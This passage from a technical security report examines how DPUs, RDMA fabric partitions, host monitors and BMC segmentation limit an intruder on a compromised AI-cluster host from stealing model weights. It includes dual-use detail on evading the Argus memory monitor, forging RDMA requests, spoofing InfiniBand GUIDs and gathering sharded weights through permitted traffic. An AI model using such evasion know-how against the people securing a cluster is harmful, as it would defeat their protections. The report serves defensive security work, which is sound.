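In its guide, NVIDIA tests the isolation by starting a server on host 1, in the red network, and trying to connect to it from host 3, in the blue network. The connection fails, but this is weak evidence of isolation. Both networks use the same range of addresses, and host 3 tries an address that the guide earlier gives for host 2, not host 1. Inside the blue network, that address may belong to host 3 itself or to host 4. The error was "connection refused", which usually means that a machine received the request but had no program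 listening on that port. A blocked packet would more often produce a timeout. A convincing test would give every host a unique address, confirm that the server is reachable from its own network and then show that no packets arrive from the other.

### A deployment step by step

NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) describes a small but complete installation in July 2026. It has two servers with one BlueField-3 each, a fast switch for their traffic and a slower management network. Virtual machines on another server run the management software, which uses Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines. The installation goes roughly like this:

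1. The administrator sets a root password on the BMC of each DPU and gives the management software the range of addresses where it can find them.
2. The software contacts each BMC, installs Ubuntu Linux and new firmware on the card, and waits while someone power-cycles the server.
3. The DPU starts up and joins a Kubernetes cluster made up only of DPUs. The servers themselves are not members, so root on a server brings no rights in this cluster.
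4. The management software installs two services on each card. One, Host-Based Networking, turns the DPU into a router that carries all the server's traffic. The other, Argus, monitors the server.
5. The administrator checks from the server that the restrictions are active. The restriction tool reports the level as "restricted", the firmware tool cannot open the card, most settings are read-only, and a request to dump the card's registers fails.

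The last step confirms that standard tools fail on an uncompromised server, but an intruder on a compromised one could make them print the output the administrator expects. The card's Arm processor is a better place to check, because the restriction tool also runs there and reports the status of every attached host.

Several shortcuts in the guide would be dangerous in production. The management software requires the same BMC root password on every DPU it manages. In the example cluster, an attacker with that password could access the DPUs in all 1,000 GPU hosts and might be able to switch off zero-trust mode on them.

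The lab also connects its first server to the management network, through a second interface with an address in the same range as the DPUs, their BMCs and the Kubernetes controllers. Near the end of the guide, the administrator logs in to the DPU from that server and only then changes the card's default password, which is printed in the guide. An intruder with root on the server could log in first with the default password, or record the new one as the administrator types it. Zero-trust mode would not help, because the intruder would be logging in the normal way with a valid password.

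The guides also do not demonstrate a restrictive policy. The servers can reach a public internet address, and in the baseline guide the lab's firewall passes any traffic that arrives from the fast network. The guides explain how to get the system working, but the operator still has to write rules like those for the example cluster's inference hosts.

### Is it small enough to verify?

BlueField does worst on the third property of a reference monitor, which is being small enough to verify. In the July 2026 deployment, each card runs a full Ubuntu system with at least ten Kubernetes pods (groups of containers that run together), and one of the two runs 13. The pods include the router, the monitoring service, several network plug-ins and Kubernetes's own components. Nobody can check this much software line by line, and some of it has privileges that would let an intruder rewrite the policy.

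*SADRA* describes a smaller alternative that checks access to remote memory in fixed logic on a programmable chip, without using a general-purpose operating system. It proves that hosts cannot use forged or revoked permissions in a formal model of the system, and it tests the model with an automated checker. The proof applies to the model and assumes that the card's logic works correctly. *SADRA* also treats as trusted any firmware or management component that can change the stored permissions. By the same standard, the trusted part of a BlueField deployment includes the card's Linux system, its BMC and the central management software.

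A large enforcement point can still be useful, because an intruder with root on the host needs a second, separate compromise to remove it. A simple packet filter with few services on the card would make that second compromise harder. But operators have reasons to add services, because vendors sell DPUs partly on how many they can run.

### Monitoring the host from the DPU

NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes Argus, a monitor that runs on the DPU and reads the server's memory directly over the internal connection between them. Argus installs nothing on the server, so an intruder has no security program there to switch off.

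Argus reads the server's memory as raw bytes, so it needs a map of where the server's version of Linux keeps its records. It uses the map to find the kernel's lists of running programs, threads and network connections, then checks them against the operator's rules. It reports ordinary changes as events and suspicious ones as alerts. In the July 2026 deployment, NVIDIA tests Argus by running a harmless command on the server. The log on the DPU shows the program's name, its full command line, the user who started it and a cryptographic hash of its file.

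Argus's alerts cover several steps of the AI cluster intrusion described earlier. Argus can flag a program that was not in the original container image, a process hidden from the operating system's normal lists, and a reverse shell, a command line that an intruder controls through an outgoing connection. It can also flag a TCP connection that carries more data than a set threshold. That alert seems particularly relevant to weight theft, but NVIDIA gives it a low severity.

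Argus depends on the host's start-up settings, although NVIDIA describes it as independent of the host and invisible to attackers. A server's IOMMU controls what memory each attached device can read. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service*, a physical server must either switch its IOMMU off or set it to passthrough, which in practice lets the DPU read all of the server's memory. The server's own operating system holds these settings, so an intruder with root could change them and restart the server, and Argus would probably lose access to that memory. If Argus went silent just after an unexpected restart, that would at least warn the operator.

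An intruder who controls the kernel can write to the host's memory, which NVIDIA's blog post calls "the authoritative source of truth for system activity". They can alter the records that Argus reads, or run their code inside a legitimate program so that no new process appears. Argus also pauses between scans, so it could miss a program that starts and finishes during a pause. Once it reaches configured limits, it stops checking further processes, threads and open files. Argus makes intruders more likely to be detected, but it cannot prove that a server is free of them.

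Argus's access to host memory also makes the DPU a more valuable target. NVIDIA says that Argus extracts information only from kernel structures, but its container must run with full privileges so that it can read all of the host's memory. An intruder who took over the DPU could use the same access to copy keys, or model weights as they pass through main memory to the GPUs. An operator who uses the DPU only as a firewall can avoid this risk by leaving the IOMMU's protection on.

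NVIDIA also offers DOCA Vault, which runs on the newer BlueField-4 and controls access to files. The DPU presents remote storage to the server as a local drive, so every file request passes through the DPU. Vault checks which process made the request, which file it is for and whether it is to open, read or write. For an inference host, the rules could allow only the model server to read the production weights and block all reads of the checkpoints. NVIDIA says these controls work even if the host's operating system is compromised. This is plausible for the checkpoints, because the DPU can refuse every request for them from the host. The rule about the model server is weaker, because Vault relies on Argus to identify the process, and Argus does so from memory that the intruder can alter.

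### Comparable designs

*Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* names AMD's Pensando and Intel's IPU as commercial alternatives to BlueField that also have Arm cores. All three can run a firewall on a processor separate from the host's, so a buyer's main question for each is what root on the host can do to the card with its factory settings.

*SADRA* cites BlueField and AWS Nitro, the system of custom cards and software in Amazon's cloud servers, as deployed systems that put security-critical functions outside the host software's control. With Nitro, Amazon operates the cards and rents out the servers, so a customer with root on a rented server is never the card's administrator. An AI developer who buys servers with BlueField cards has to create this separation within its own organisation, by choosing the right mode and keeping the cards' passwords away from the people and programs that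 use the hosts. Renting from Amazon provides the separation automatically, but the developer has to trust Amazon's management systems and has less opportunity to inspect them.

If any of these cards enforces rules only at the sender, it may allow a request after the operator has revoked permission, because the revocation may not have reached it yet. SADRA therefore puts a card at each end of the connection. The card in the requesting host checks which process sent the request, which the card at the other end cannot determine. The card in front of the resource checks whether the permission is still valid. The same division would suit the weight store. If an inference host's DPU missed the message that its loading window had closed, a gateway at the storage servers would still refuse the request.

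### What enforcement costs

Operators tend to turn off security features that slow down a cluster, so speed affects protection too. NVIDIA says that NIC mode on BlueField-3 uses less power and gives better network performance than running the Arm cores, which gives operators a reason to choose NIC mode even though the DPU enforces no limits in it. NVIDIA's two deployment guides include the following tests between a pair of servers.

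| Test | Router service (2026 guide) | Virtual network service (2025 guide) |
|---|---|---|
| TCP throughput, 16 connections | 183 Gbit/s | 195 Gbit/s |
| RDMA write throughput, 1 MB messages | 179 Gbit/s | 236 Gbit/s |
| RDMA read latency, typical | 3.7 microseconds | 13.8 microseconds |
| RDMA read latency, slowest 1% | At least 30.1 microseconds | At least 29.7 microseconds |

These figures show that a DPU in zero-trust mode can carry a lot of traffic. At 183 Gbit/s, the example model's terabyte of weights would cross the card in about 44 seconds, well inside the 15-minute window. The tests do not measure how much enforcement slows traffic, because NVIDIA did not repeat them on the same servers without the DPU's services. The tests also used different settings, so the services may not account for all of the gap in typical latency. The 236 Gbit/s result is hard to explain, because the 2025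 guide connects each server through a single port that it lists as 200 Gbit/s.

*Gryphon* (2025) reports measurements from a production environment for a large-cloud gateway that uses DPUs to forward traffic. When the number of simultaneous flows increased from 10,000 to a million, average latency for traffic that the DPU handled in hardware rose by less than a microsecond, even with logging and encryption switched on. The paper also reports a gap between hardware and software processing, and suggests that moving packets between the two accounts for some of it. This fits BlueField's division into a fast and a slow path, where established connections are handled quickly and anything that needs the Arm cores takes longer.

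SADRA gives the clearest comparison of performance with and without enforcement, although on a different kind of card. It sustained 89.5 Gbit/s while checking every request, compared with 90 to 91 Gbit/s without checks. In a test with a recommendation model, throughput stayed within 1.8% of the unprotected system. SADRA's checks are simple operations in fixed hardware, so a DPU that inspects traffic content in software is unlikely to match this result. *TurboRetry* (2026), which uses BlueField-3 to absorb floods of connection requests, reports that it is difficult to get both low latency and high throughput when moving network functions from the host to the card.

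The rate of new connections is likely to be the tightest limit, because the first packet of each connection has to go through the Arm cores. NVIDIA's guides cover measurements of bandwidth and latency but not of how many new connections a card can accept per second. This limit should rarely matter for the example inference host, because the AI gateway can keep a modest number of connections open and send many users' requests through each. A research host that briefly contacts many services would put more load on the card. An intruder could also try to overload the Arm cores by opening connections as fast as possible. This would mostly cut off the intruder's own host, but it might also slow down Argus, which runs on the same cores.

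Under the example policy, an inference host may reply on connections that the gateway opens, but may not open its own to the gateway. To tell a reply from a new request, the card has to record which side started each connection, which is called connection tracking. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* lists a fault in which certain complex flows that use connection tracking may fail to move to the hardware. Those flows would presumably stay on the slow path, where the policy would still apply but every packet would take up the Arm cores' time. An operator should therefore test the exact rules they intend to use, with realistic traffic, before relying on the vendor's throughput figures. NVIDIA advertises policy enforcement at up to 800 Gbit/s for BlueField-4, without saying which rules were active at that speed.

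## Do the limits hold on the GPU fabric and the management network?

A DPU on the front-end network does not cover a host's other connections: the GPU fabric, the NVLink connections between its GPUs, and the management network that its BMC uses. An intruder blocked on the front-end network will try these next. Switches in accelerator fabrics can keep groups of hosts apart, but they don't normally check individual requests the way a storage gateway can. The Foundation for American Innovation therefore slightly overstated the problem when it concluded that these fabrics have no inspection or enforcement points.

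### How hosts read each other's memory

On an ordinary connection, the receiving machine's operating system handles the incoming data, so a firewall there can refuse it. RDMA removes that step to save time. As Inavolu and Hasan (2026), in *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs*, lay it out, a transfer works roughly like this:

1. A program on host A registers a region of memory with A's network adapter and receives a number called a remote key, or rkey.
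2. A sends the region's address and rkey to host B, usually over an ordinary TCP connection. The two adapters set up a queue pair, which is RDMA's equivalent of a connection.
3. When B wants to read or write the region, its adapter sends a packet with the queue pair's number, a sequence number, the memory address, the length and the rkey.
4. A's adapter compares these with its own records. If they match, it reads or writes the memory itself, without involving A's processor or operating system.

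The region can be in GPU memory. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes GPUDirect RDMA, which lets compatible adapters access GPU memory without first copying the data through the host's main memory.

An rkey works like a password sent with every request. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) explains that anyone with a valid rkey and the matching address can read or write the memory region without further authentication. Because these reads and writes skip software checks, an attacker with a stolen key can copy data out quickly, and the victim may never notice.

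An intruder with root on a training host already has some of these keys, because the other hosts in the job had to send them for the job to run. The intruder can use them to read whatever memory those hosts registered. That may be only the communication buffers, which expose the data passing through them, or it may be most of a host's GPU memory.

### Forged requests

*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) examined whether an attacker without a key could get past the adapter's checks, either from an end host or from inside the network. Taranov (2021) reports that the team found ten vulnerabilities and implemented six attacks.

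A forged packet has to contain the right queue pair number, sequence number, address and rkey. An rkey has 32 bits, so guessing one could take up to four billion tries. But Taranov and Rothenberger list weaknesses that make each of the four values easier to predict in the notes to their attack code. Keys were not random enough, and some key generators started from a fixed state. Memory regions had consecutive addresses, queue pair numbers went up in order, and sequence numbers could start from a fixed value. The team used such weaknesses to inject packets into other machines' connections, access memory without permission and break connections.

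*NeVerMore* (2022) extended this work to NVMe over Fabrics, a protocol that lets a host use another machine's solid-state drive over the network. An attacker without administrator rights could write to a remote drive or send a victim false data that appeared to come from one. The packet forgery worked even with IPsec, a standard form of network encryption, switched on. This is plausible if IPsec authenticates the machine and not the program, since the forged packets come from a machine with a valid encryption key. On a cluster that stores checkpoints this way, such an attack could corrupt a model as well as expose it.

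These tests used adapters that are now several years old, and manufacturers may have fixed the predictable numbers, but the underlying design has changed less. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) still describes the standard checks as insufficient, and Inavolu and Hasan show RDMA data crossing a 2026 AI cluster unencrypted. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads*, by contrast, argues that the adapter and switch hardware enforces the keys, so even root on a compromised server cannot override them. Root may be unable to override the check, but the check only establishes that the key is correct, and root on a training host can look up the correct key in the job's memory.

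### Defences for remote memory

Researchers have put stronger checks in the adapter, in the switch and at both ends of the connection. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues designed sRDMA, in which the adapters authenticate and encrypt each message. This should stop forgery and eavesdropping by machines elsewhere on the network, but it protects much less against a compromised host that is a legitimate party to the connection.

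Bedrock, a system by Xing, Hsu and colleagues, puts source authentication, access control and logging in programmable switches. It needs no changes to the hosts' adapters or operating systems, and transfers run at normal RDMA speed. An attacker with root on a host cannot switch it off, which is its main advantage here. The logs are also valuable because RDMA otherwise leaves investigators very little evidence.

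*MTRDMA* (2026) deals with a different problem, in which one user of a shared adapter creates so many connections and memory regions that everyone else slows down. Its quotas cut the victim's slowdown from 94.5% to 0.08%. Software on the host enforces these quotas, and the system is designed for users who do not control the host, so an intruder with root could presumably remove the quotas.

*SADRA*, with its cards at both ends of the connection, comes closest to solving the problem of stolen keys. It replaces the rkey with a capability, a protected token that specifies who may use it, which range of memory it covers and what the holder may do there. The hardware of the card in the requesting host observes which process makes each request, so the card rejects a token that an intruder has copied into another process. If the token is valid, the card replaces it with a second token that represents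 the authority of the whole host, and the card at the memory's end checks that second token. *SADRA* compares 22 earlier capability systems and finds that none checks every request at both ends, and that fewer than half control access between machines at all.

An intruder with root can probably still run code inside the training process, and SADRA would then allow the intruder whatever that process is permitted to do. The design also does not cover attempts to overload the system. The research prototype is several times slower than a single port on a current GPU fabric.

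### Partitions on InfiniBand

Operators cannot yet buy checks like SADRA's for a GPU fabric, so they mainly limit which hosts can exchange packets. How they do this depends on the type of fabric. InfiniBand, which comes from supercomputing, has a central controller called the subnet manager, which discovers every switch and adapter, works out the routes and programs the devices. The subnet manager sits on the same network as the hosts it manages, unlike a DPU's controller.

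InfiniBand's equivalent of a VLAN is a partition. Every data packet carries a 16-bit partition key, and the top bit shows whether the sender is a full or limited member. Full members can communicate with everyone in the partition, but limited members cannot communicate with each other.

The most detailed public account of defending these partitions comes from Oracle, whose cloud customers rent whole servers and have root on them. A customer who attacks the fabric is therefore in the same position as an intruder on a compromised host. Oracle creates a separate partition for each customer cluster. Every adapter is also a limited member of a default partition, through which it can reach the subnet manager but not other customers. The adapter's firmware enforces the partition, and the switch checks each packet again on its way in and out. The switch's check matters more, because the intruder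 has root on the machine that contains the adapter. Oracle also allows only signed firmware on its adapters, but signed firmware can still have flaws.

The subnet manager assigns adapters to partitions by GUID, a 64-bit hardware identifier. Oracle found that an intruder with root access to a host can change its adapter's GUID, although NVIDIA calls spoofing "nearly impossible" because every device has a hard-coded GUID. Oracle's account is more convincing because its engineers found this while preparing the fabric for hostile customers. Without further protection, an intruder on a research host could copy a training host's GUID and try to join its partition. At best, the subnet manager would detect the duplicate and cut off both hosts.

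Oracle addresses this with a file that lists which GUID belongs at each switch port. Its staff record the GUIDs when they test each rack in the factory. If an unexpected GUID appears at a port, the subnet manager disables only that port. NVIDIA recommends the same kind of file, despite its claim about spoofing.

An intruder could also pose as the subnet manager and reprogram the fabric. To prevent this, devices reject configuration commands that lack a 64-bit management key. Oracle says most InfiniBand installations use one key for the whole network, so an intruder who learned it could reconfigure every device. Oracle gives each device its own key and changes the keys daily. It also sets the adapters to block such management packets from the host, and locks the setting with a private key before handing the server to the customer. The host can still send other requests to the subnet manager,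 so Oracle limits their rate.

Suppose the example cluster's 1,000 GPU hosts share one fabric, each inference host serves its model alone, and research jobs use up to eight hosts. Giving each job its own partition would change what one compromised host can reach as follows.

| Compromised host | GPU hosts in reach on an undivided fabric | In reach with one partition per job |
|---|---|---|
| Research host | 999 | At most 7 |
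| Inference host | 999 | 0 |
| Training host | 999 | 599 |

The inference hosts benefit most because each holds a full copy of the model and needs no fabric connection to the other 319. They would need fabric connections if the operator used some hosts to process prompts and others to generate replies, an increasingly common design that sends large amounts of data between the two groups over RDMA.

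### Virtual networks on Ethernet

Many AI clusters instead use Ethernet for the GPU fabric, with RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE). RoCE's second version puts RDMA messages inside ordinary UDP/IP packets, which routers can forward, so operators can use the VLANs and access lists they already know.

On Oracle's RoCE clusters, a host cannot use the fabric until it has authenticated through 802.1X, a standard for admitting devices to a network. The switch then configures the host's port for its cluster. The systems that decide whether to admit a host are on a separate network that the host cannot reach, so they are easier to defend than a subnet manager on the fabric itself.

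An Ethernet fabric port can carry other traffic besides RDMA. If a host's remote login service listens on every network interface, an intruder on a neighbouring host can try to log in through the GPU fabric, bypassing the DPU. RoCE packets all go to UDP port 4791, so the switches can drop almost everything else. The hosts then have to exchange their addresses and rkeys over the front-end network, which the DPU filters.

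Software that divides the front-end network may have no effect on the fabric. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (2026) points out that the network policies administrators write for each Kubernetes workload apply to IP traffic and do not cover RDMA. It describes a cluster with HPE's Slingshot fabric, where containers on the same host would share access to the RDMA hardware by default. The solution was to give each container its own virtual network identifier, a number similar to a VLAN's. This separates the containers as long as none has broken out, but an attacker with root on the host may be able to change the assignment. An administrator who has written strict Kubernetes policies could easily believe that the research jobs are isolated when they still share a fabric.

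Ultra Ethernet, a newer standard, isolates jobs from one another. According to SemiAnalysis, each endpoint on an adapter belongs to one job and can communicate only with endpoints that have the same job number. A trusted service creates and removes the jobs. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC*, the first full specification dates from June 2025, and the new protocol and RoCE are likely to coexist for some time.

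### What encryption adds and costs

Inavolu and Hasan explain that RDMA bypasses the operating system's usual encryption, including TLS and IPsec in the kernel, so someone who taps a cable or controls a switch can read the data. In their design, a DPU encrypts RDMA traffic with MACsec, a standard that protects one network link at a time.

MACsec leaves data readable inside every switch along the path. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC* argues that MACsec and IPsec suit general networks better than AI clusters, because they protect links and flows rather than a particular job or user. Ultra Ethernet therefore includes its own encryption, which can give a job a protected domain.

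It is hard to tell from published measurements how much encryption would slow a large GPU fabric. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) tested encryption inside a switch to spare the hosts' processors, and the switch became the bottleneck at higher rates. The hosts had 40 Gbit/s network cards, much slower than those in a current AI cluster. Dedicated encryption hardware in the network card should do better, but an operator would need to measure it with a real training job, where small delays on one host can hold up all the others.

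Encryption also protects the fabric much better from outsiders than from a compromised host. A host in the job has the keys, or controls the programs that use them, and its adapter decrypts whatever arrives. Against an intruder who controls a host, encryption mainly helps by preventing hosts outside the job from forging messages or reading traffic that reaches them by mistake.

### SuperNICs and BlueField Astra

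On many NVIDIA clusters, the adapter between a host and the GPU fabric is a BlueField-3 SuperNIC. NVIDIA ships it in NIC mode, in which its Arm cores are inactive and the host controls the card. To make these cards enforce rules, an operator would have to change the mode on all eight in every host. In practice, the switches are often the only enforcement points on the fabric that someone with root on a host does not control.

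In January 2026, NVIDIA announced a different approach called BlueField Astra, in which a BlueField-4 DPU has a dedicated connection to each of the host's ConnectX-9 SuperNICs. The operator sends policies to the DPU through its out-of-band port, and the DPU programs them into the SuperNICs without involving the host. The SuperNICs enforce the policies in hardware, so the high-speed traffic does not have to pass through the DPU. The host can send and receive data on the fabric but cannot see or change the configuration. NVIDIA says this is the first time the DPU has controlled all network traffic to and from the host.

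If it works as described, Astra would close the most obvious gap in a DPU's coverage. Rules that now exist only on the switches could also apply at the sender's adapter, where root on the host could not change them. Astra could stop a research host from contacting a training host, but it would have to let the training hosts contact each other, so NVIDIA's claim that the design "prevents lateral movement" is too strong.

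Astra's availability is limited. NVIDIA's announcement describes it as part of the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack system, and the BlueField-4 datasheet mentions only "select" Rubin platforms with ConnectX-9 cards. An operator with eight-GPU hosts like those in the example cluster should not assume that buying BlueField-4 includes Astra. NVIDIA expected early availability of BlueField-4 during 2026, and *NVIDIA Adds 1,000x Faster DOCA Security to BlueField-4 STX*, an item on an investor news site, reports that Vera Rubin systems have reached full production. Neither is evidence that an operator has switched Astra on. As of early December 2026, the public evidence for Astra seems to consist of NVIDIA's own descriptions, with no named cluster that uses it and no independent test. The design is promising, but a security plan should not yet depend on it.

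### Links between GPUs

NVLink lets GPUs read one another's memory directly. In an eight-GPU host, it gives an intruder no path to other hosts, and an intruder with root on the host can already access all eight GPUs. NVLink matters more when several customers or jobs share a server, and in rack systems where it connects GPUs in different hosts.

NVSwitches, the chips that connect the GPUs, can divide them into partitions. Yin and Wang (2026) tested this in *The Serialized Bridge* on a server with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs. Fabric Manager, a program on the host, offered 15 partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four each, four with two each and eight with one each. They started two confidential virtual machines at once and gave each a two-GPU partition. (Hardware encrypts the memory of a confidential virtual machine so that the host's operating system cannot read it.) Each machine could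 see only its own two GPUs. In a separate measurement, two GPUs in the same partition exchanged data at 510 GB/s.

The isolation therefore worked between two well-behaved tenants, on one server that the researchers had for a limited time. They did not test a malicious host. The software that configures the partitions runs on the host, so an intruder with root on the host could change them. A tenant can obtain signed evidence from the hardware about its virtual machine and its GPUs, but not about Fabric Manager or the routing tables in the NVSwitches. Yin and Wang call this a remaining trust gap. They suggest moving Fabric Manager into a separate virtual machine that can prove what software it runs.

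Encrypting NVLink traffic should reduce the damage from routing errors. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much this slows work on a server with eight B200 GPUs by running the same jobs with and without NVIDIA's confidential computing. Serving a large model over all eight GPUs slowed by about 3%, and training slowed by 10 to 13%. They attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted communication between the GPUs. The same slowdown in the example cluster's training job would be like losing 480 to 624 of its 4,800 GPUs. The study does not cover RDMA between hosts, so a job that encrypts both kinds of traffic could slow down more.

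### The BMC and the management network

Guo and Tomlinson note that a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) controls its firmware and how it boots, which gives the BMC more power over the server than the operating system has. Firmware attacks can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. If an administrator wipes a research host after an intrusion, an intruder in its BMC can take over the host again when it restarts.

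A BMC is less useful for copying weights directly from GPU memory, because restarting the server erases them. An intruder could instead use it to boot a modified operating system on an inference host and wait for the model server to load the weights again. To prevent this, the storage service can release weights only to hosts that use a security chip to prove they booted approved software.

An intruder with root can often reach the host's BMC without using any network. Most servers have an internal channel that lets the operating system read sensors and change BMC settings, and on many of them root can use it to create a BMC account without knowing an existing password. The intruder may also be able to attack the BMC's firmware through this channel. Once their code is running on the BMC, they have a port on the management network.

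Reaching other machines' BMCs usually takes this extra step, unless the operator has connected the host to the management network, as in NVIDIA's lab deployment. Some servers also let the BMC share one of the host's network ports, which saves a cable but removes the physical separation. Guo and Tomlinson list insecure remote interfaces, memory flaws and leaked credentials among known BMC weaknesses. An attacker could use one flaw or shared password on every server of the same model.

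The example cluster would have 2,030 BMCs if every machine has one and each GPU host's DPU has another. On an undivided management network, code on one BMC could try to connect to the other 2,029, as well as to the switches and power equipment. But BMCs have no reason to communicate with each other. If the management switches let each BMC exchange traffic only with the ten management servers, it can reach ten machines instead of more than 2,000. This is one of the easiest improvements to make, because the traffic is light and follows a simple pattern, and a mistake does not stop a training job.

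The operator also needs to protect the connection at both ends. On the host, this means disabling the internal channel, or restricting it to reading sensors where the server allows that. On the management side, each BMC should have its own password, and administrators should connect through a single gateway that requires strong authentication and records what they do. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management plane as Tier-0, a label for systems whose compromise gives an attacker control over everything else. It also recommends vetting firmware suppliers and monitoring the management network where possible.

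The ten management servers are still exposed to the BMCs they manage, because a compromised BMC can send them malformed replies. Anyone who controls these servers may also control the fabric's rules, because Astra's policies travel through the DPU's out-of-band port and, on an InfiniBand fabric, the operator's control system sends the subnet manager the list of hosts in each partition.

### Why the smallest segment is often the whole job

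Microsegmentation would ideally restrict a training host to a handful of connections, as it does for an inference host on the front-end network, but training makes this difficult. In the simplest arrangement, each group of GPUs processes different data and calculates how the weights should change. All the groups must then combine their results, in an operation called all-reduce, before any group can start the next step, so if a rule blocks one host, the other 599 soon have to wait. Guo and Tomlinson describe these exchanges as frequent and very large.

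One common way to perform an all-reduce is to arrange the hosts in a ring, so that each exchanges data only with its two neighbours. A ring of the 600 training hosts uses 1,200 of the 359,400 ordered pairs of hosts. An operator could in principle allow only those pairs, which would cut the number of hosts each one can reach directly from 599 to two.

This would be fragile because the communication software sets its pattern when the job starts and may change it after a failure. With interruptions as frequent as those in Meta's Llama 3 run, the fabric's rules would have to change several times a day. Some models also need much denser connections. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, sends each piece of text to a few of its specialised parts, which may be on any of many hosts.

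Even perfect rules of this kind might not protect the weights, because the permitted traffic can include the weights themselves. In a widely used method called fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU stores a slice of the model and collects the rest from other GPUs, one layer at a time, as needed. If the example job splits its weights this way over all 600 hosts, each host stores about 1.7 GB, but the full terabyte passes through it at every training step. An intruder with root access to one host could save each layer as it arrives and assemble the whole model without making a forbidden connection.

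Other ways of dividing the work reveal less. If each host keeps a fixed part of the model and exchanges only intermediate results with hosts that have other parts, an intruder on one host does not automatically receive the rest. Engineers normally choose a training method for speed and memory, but the choice also affects the blast radius. A security team therefore needs to know which method a job uses before assuming that a training host exposes only a fragment of the model.

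For most large jobs, the realistic boundary is around the whole job. The operator can create a partition when the job starts, admit only the job's hosts, and remove them when it ends, as Oracle removes a server when a customer gives it up. Within that boundary, the operator can request that programs register as little memory as possible and can block ordinary logins over the fabric. An intruder who can read a neighbouring host's buffers would still need a software flaw or a stolen credential to get root on that host.

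The 600 hosts still share much of their risk. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of compromise in a year, an intruder would have about a 45% chance of getting into at least one, so it makes sense to keep user input, experimental code and unreviewed software packages off all of them, including hosts that hold nothing valuable when idle. Front-end rules also offer less protection if the intruder can spread between hosts. A storage service that lets each training host read only its own 12 GB of a checkpoint protects the other 599 shares from an intruder on one host, but an intruder who uses the fabric to take over all 600 can collect the full 7 TB.

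## Can an intruder on the host take over the DPU?

A DPU limits a compromised host only if the intruder cannot also take over the card. NVIDIA claims that attackers cannot bypass BlueField's policies, but in July 2026 it disclosed three flaws that could let a user on the host's side run code on the card. Fixes exist for all three, and there are no public reports of attacks exploiting the flaws. NVIDIA's claim is therefore wrong for cards with old firmware, and it holds for updated cards only if no similar flaws remain.

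### What the host can still touch

Zero-trust mode takes the administrator's tools away from the host, but the host still has to send and receive data through the card. To do this it gives the card instructions, and software on the card interprets them. A mistake in that software can give an intruder a way in. The host has five main channels to the card:

- Device commands. The host's driver asks the card's firmware to set up queues, address filters and so on. Gupta, Duyck and colleagues (2026), in *From ASIC to Fleet*, an account of the network card that Meta designed for itself, counted more than 170 Ethernet commands for a typical vendor's card, leaving out those for RDMA and debugging.
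- Virtual functions. One card can present itself as many smaller ones, so that each virtual machine or container gets its own. Each of these has its own access to the command interface.
- Emulated devices. A DPU can imitate a standard network card or disk, known as a virtio device, and a program on the DPU handles the requests. NVIDIA's *Networking BlueField-3 Firmware Release Notes* give a maximum of about 2,000 such devices on one card.
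- Management interfaces. The card accepts management messages, including firmware updates, over PCIe (the server's main internal connection) and a slower link called SMBus.
- Shared memory. The card reads instructions and data from the host's main memory, which an intruder with root can change at any moment. Argus, NVIDIA's monitoring service, also interprets the kernel's records there. A flaw in Argus could let an intruder attack the DPU just by writing to the host's own memory.

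Gupta and colleagues describe a host driver update at Meta that accidentally overwrote firmware registers on network cards shared by several servers. This broke the isolation between servers on tens of thousands of machines. The damage survived reboots and a return to the old kernel, and engineers spent weeks repairing hosts one by one. The cards were not DPUs in zero-trust mode, but the incident is a good reason to doubt that separate firmware alone protects a card from its host.

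### The flaws published in July 2026

Two of the July flaws, CVE-2025-23350 and CVE-2025-23351, are in the command interface. According to NVIDIA's entries in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws, a local user with access to a virtual function can make the card write outside the intended area of its memory, and may then be able to run any code on it (reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350*, 2026, and *CVE-2025-23351*, 2026). Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54608* (2026) gives a customer's virtual machine or container as an example of such a user.

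The third flaw, CVE-2026-65094, is in the software that emulates a virtio network card on BlueField-3. According to Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks*, a user with few privileges in a virtual machine could send a message that writes to memory, choosing both the data and the location. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists the same corrected versions and dates the update to 28 July, but does not give the CVE number.

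All three flaws score 9.0 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. The table compares them with earlier ones in the same product family.

| Flaw and publication date | Where it is | Access needed | Possible result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23350 and CVE-2025-23351, July 2026 | Command interface | Local user with a virtual function | Run code on the card | 9.0 |
| CVE-2026-65094, July 2026 | Emulated network card | User with few privileges in a virtual machine | Run code | 9.0 |
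| CVE-2025-33215, March 2026 | Emulated disk | Malicious virtual machine | Cut off storage for other virtual machines | 6.8 |
| CVE-2025-23299, October 2025 | Management interface | High privileges | Run code | 6.7 |
| CVE-2025-23256, September 2025 | Management interface | Local access | Change the card's configuration | 8.7 |
| CVE-2024-0106, November 2024 | Host firmware for the DPU | Not specified | Tamper with data, expose some information or disrupt service | None from NIST |
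| CVE-2023-25519, September 2023 | Host firmware for the DPU | A "restricted host" | Gain privileges | 7.8 |

An intruder with root on a host usually has more access than the July flaws require. They can normally create a virtual function if the card's settings allow any, and can use any emulated devices the card presents to the host.

The two command flaws also affect NVIDIA's ConnectX adapters, which have no Arm cores, so the fault is probably in firmware that both product lines share. An intruder would then gain control of that firmware before gaining control of the DPU's Linux system. That alone could defeat the policy, because the firmware controls the packet-processing hardware that carries out the virtual switch's decisions. A similar flaw in a ConnectX-9 would also undermine BlueField Astra, which enforces its rules in those adapters.

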